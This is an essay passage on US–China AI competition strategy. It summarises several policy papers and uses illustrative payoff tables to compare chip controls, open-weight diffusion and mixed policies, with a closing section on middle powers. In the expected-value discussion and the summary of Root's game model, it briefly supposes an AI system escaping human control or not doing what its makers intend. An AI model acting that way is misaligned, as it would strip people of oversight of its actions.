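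The essay takes American advantage over China as its goal, and Sullivan served in the government that introduced the chip controls. But he and Feldman concede that the controls would be "essentially useless" if China developed a good alternative to American computing technology. They advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worlds where the United States could lose most. Intelligence agencies would watch for changes in the answers to the three questions and revise the odds of each world.

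### Five races and six strategies

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the competition by activity instead. Kahl is a former Pentagon official and Mitre works at RAND. They think the United States and China are in five races:

- to innovate, with AGI as the prize
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption
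- to supply the world's chips, data centres and technical standards
- a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid.

They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and a much weaker position in the others. American security agencies don't get early access to new models and buy them slowly, while the Chinese state requires civilian companies to cooperate with the military. American firms also invest mainly in rich countries, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America open to cheaper Chinese systems.

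Kahl and Mitre's division of AI competition into several races is a useful correction to talk of a single finish line, but it leaves open what a government should do when two of the races conflict. They recommend strict chip controls for the first race and wide sales of American computing for the fourth. A data centre in Malaysia that serves Chinese customers falls under both policies. Kahl later argued in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in AI.

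*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six "archetypal" strategies. A ChatGPT summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists the strategies' aims as technological leadership, faster adoption at home, a central place in the world's AI networks, safety, benefits for the American people, and benefits for the rest of the world. The first two correspond to the two views of power. The other four matter to either kind of strategy, because voters who see AI only as a threat to their jobs may turn against both data centres and adoption.

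### How the odds change the choice

The table below compares three policies in two worlds, one where a frontier lead is decisive and one where it is not. "Restrict and race" means denying chips to rivals, guarding the best models, and putting most resources into the frontier. "Spread and adapt" means open-weight models, free trade in chips, and public money for training and adoption. The third policy, a mix, keeps some controls and a strong frontier industry but puts most public effort into adoption and resilience. The payoffs are illustrative, with 0 as the country's present position, and p is the probability that a frontier lead is decisive.

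| Policy | Payoff if a frontier lead is decisive | Payoff if wide use matters more | Expected payoff, p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict and race | 50 | 20 | 21.5 | 26 | 41 |
| Spread and adapt | −100 | 60 | 52 | 28 | −52 |
| Mix | 20 | 50 | 48.5 | 44 | 29 |

Each strategy's expected payoff is p times its first payoff plus 1 − p times its second. With these figures, spreading is best if p is below about 8 per cent, racing is best if p is above 50 per cent, and the mix is best in between.

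A small probability can determine the best strategy if the loss is large enough. If a rival's dominance would be permanent, the loss might be 1,000 rather than 100. At p = 5 per cent, the expected payoff of spreading would then fall from 52 to 7, far below that of the mix. The mix is then better than spreading once p passes about 1 per cent.

This reasoning can also count against racing. If racing in the first world brings a 10 per cent chance of a war or of an AI system that escapes human control, again with a payoff of −1,000, the expected payoff there falls from 50 to −55. The mix is then better than racing at every value of p, as long as the mix's own chance of such a disaster stays below about 7 per cent. Supporters of racing often include the first catastrophe in their reasoning but leave out this second one.

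A payoff of 20 for racing in the second world may also be too high. CSIS warns that the American economy increasingly depends on a single path of ever larger models, chips and data centres. It puts American growth in the first half of 2025 at 0.1 per cent, excluding information-processing equipment and software. Some of the money spent on these would otherwise have gone into other things, so the figure exaggerates the dependence, but a disappointment in AI would clearly be expensive.

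The table also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who respond to each other. In its simplest game, a prisoner's dilemma, both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of decisive new weapons or a first strike makes this worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

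### Can anyone know the odds?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on calculations like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe such estimates as speculation that "pseudo-quantification" makes respectable. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences to count, as an insurer has for fires, or an accepted theory from which to derive the odds, as an astronomer has for an asteroid's path. They are writing about estimates of human extinction, but a decisive frontier lead in AI is just as unprecedented. The objection is strongest where the losses are largest, because anyone can justify almost any measure by imagining a bigger catastrophe.

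In their first essay on AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. In the table, that would make the payoff for racing in the second world a large loss. If that payoff were −100 instead of 20, racing would be the best choice only if p were above 83 per cent.

However, a government that refuses to estimate p still has to choose a policy, and its choice makes sense only for some values of p. It does not need an exact figure. Someone who puts p at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent disagree a great deal about AI, but with the original payoffs both should choose the mix. But the payoffs are guesses too, and the range of p for which the mix is best depends on them.

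In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) proposes a different rule. Leaders would first rule out strategies that risk catastrophic and irreversible harm, including to people in other countries, and weigh national advantage only among those that remain. This would stop a government from risking disaster for a few points of growth. But every policy in the table may carry some risk of disaster, so leaders would still have to judge how much risk to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal in itself.

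### Policies that help in both worlds

Mazarr and Agachi recommend starting with "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking under any of their six strategies. Cyber defence, for example, makes models harder to steal and power grids harder to disable, which matters in a race. It also lets hospitals and small firms use AI with less fear of a break-in. The exception is very heavy protection of a frontier project, which could panic a rival.

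Government expertise also helps either way. Officials who can test a new model themselves are more likely to recognise a dangerous capability and less likely to buy software that nobody will use. Mazarr lists public-sector AI competence among the steps in RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, add that leaders need adaptable plans however much they expect from AI, because a crisis could come this decade.

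More electricity helps developers train large models and helps everyone else run them. If demand for AI is lower than expected, factories and homes can still use a new power line, while a data centre full of ageing chips is hard to use for anything else. Public spending on the grid is therefore safer than public spending on data centres.

Monitoring how people use AI is cheap by comparison. Surveys of workers would show where adoption is failing, and reports from frontier companies on how much of their research AI does would give some warning of a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

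### Policies that conflict

Open-weight releases, chip denial and central control of AI development are harder to decide on, because a policy that helps if one view is right does damage if the other is. A government that wants a mix needs a starting position on each of these issues and some idea of which signs would change its mind. The signs below are inferences from the arguments on both sides.

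| Policy | Starting position | Sign that it should be stricter | Sign that it should be looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Allow release after tests for hacking and biological dangers | New models help attackers more than defenders, even when defenders get them first | Defences hold, and restrictions only send users to equally capable foreign models |
| Chip denial | Keep the newest chips from China | Chinese models fall further behind as compute gets scarcer, especially in hacking or weapons | Chinese factories can meet demand with competitive chips |
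| Central control | Leave development to several companies, with outside inspection | AI does nearly all AI research, progress keeps accelerating, and rivals cannot copy it | Rivals match each breakthrough within months |

The starting positions depend partly on which mistakes a government can correct. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, so the tests have to come before release. A government that blocks chip sales can permit them later, but it cannot take back chips already sold. Blocking sales can also do lasting harm if it helps Huawei build an industry that would not otherwise exist.

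Central control is the hardest option to reverse. In the most dangerous of their eight worlds, Sullivan and Feldman would consider a new Manhattan Project, possibly with wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Even then, they are unsure whether a single secure project would be better than several competing laboratories, which might find answers faster. In a world where AI advances more slowly, merging the laboratories would end that competition for little benefit.

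These signs are useful only if a government can act on them in time. If Congress needs twelve months to pass a law, and the sign appears four months before a decisive capability, the law comes eight months late. Legislators could instead grant some powers in advance, define the evidence that would activate them, and set an expiry date, without which emergency powers could easily become permanent. This approach is close to what LawAI, a legal research institute, calls "radical optionality", which means keeping policy flexible while the course of AI is uncertain.

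### Countries that cannot lead

Most governments have no realistic chance of leading in AI, so they have to decide whose technology to use. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) describes three situations that the "middle powers", roughly the G20 countries apart from the United States and China, might face.

If both great powers treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, a middle power has to pick a patron. To be accepted as a trusted partner, it must be hard to replace in the patron's supply chain and able to protect models and chips from theft. The Netherlands has an advantage because of ASML, while a country that only buys AI has little to offer.

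If both great powers sell AI roughly as other countries sell oil, a middle power mainly needs income to pay for it, which it could earn from manufacturing, natural resources or useful data. It could also buy from both sides, much as India keeps economic ties with the United States and tolerable relations with China.

The choice is hardest for a middle power if the United States restricts its best models and China sells its models cheaply or gives them away. The middle power then has to choose between expensive access to the frontier and a model several months older at a much lower price. The older model may be good enough for offices and factories. But if a restricted model later proves essential for defence, a country that has already moved to the Chinese side may not get it.

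The situation in late 2026 looks most like this third case. But the American AI Exports Program also resembles a strategy that Leicht places between the military and commercial ones, in which a great power uses access to AI to win allies.

The British politician Tom Tugendhat sets a stricter standard for independence in *The New Bipolar World of AI*. He defines sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate and secure one's own foundational AI systems, so access to someone else's is not enough. Very few countries could meet that standard, and a country that mainly wants higher productivity may not need to. The standard makes more sense for defence, where a supplier that can withdraw a model in a crisis has power over the buyer.

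The ability to switch suppliers is a cheaper form of protection. Suppose a government spends an extra $50 million a year to keep its public services compatible with both American and Chinese models, and a sudden loss of access would otherwise cost it $2 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off is above 2.5 per cent a year. These figures are invented, but a finance ministry could do the same calculation with its own.

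Leicht identifies three developments that middle powers should watch: how useful AI becomes to armies compared with businesses, whether the gap between the best models and freely available ones grows, and whether American chips stay scarce. A wider gap makes a patron more valuable. If the gap narrows, a country can do more with open-weight models on its own computers, though it will still need a chip supplier. It can keep using those models even if the developer stops publishing new ones.
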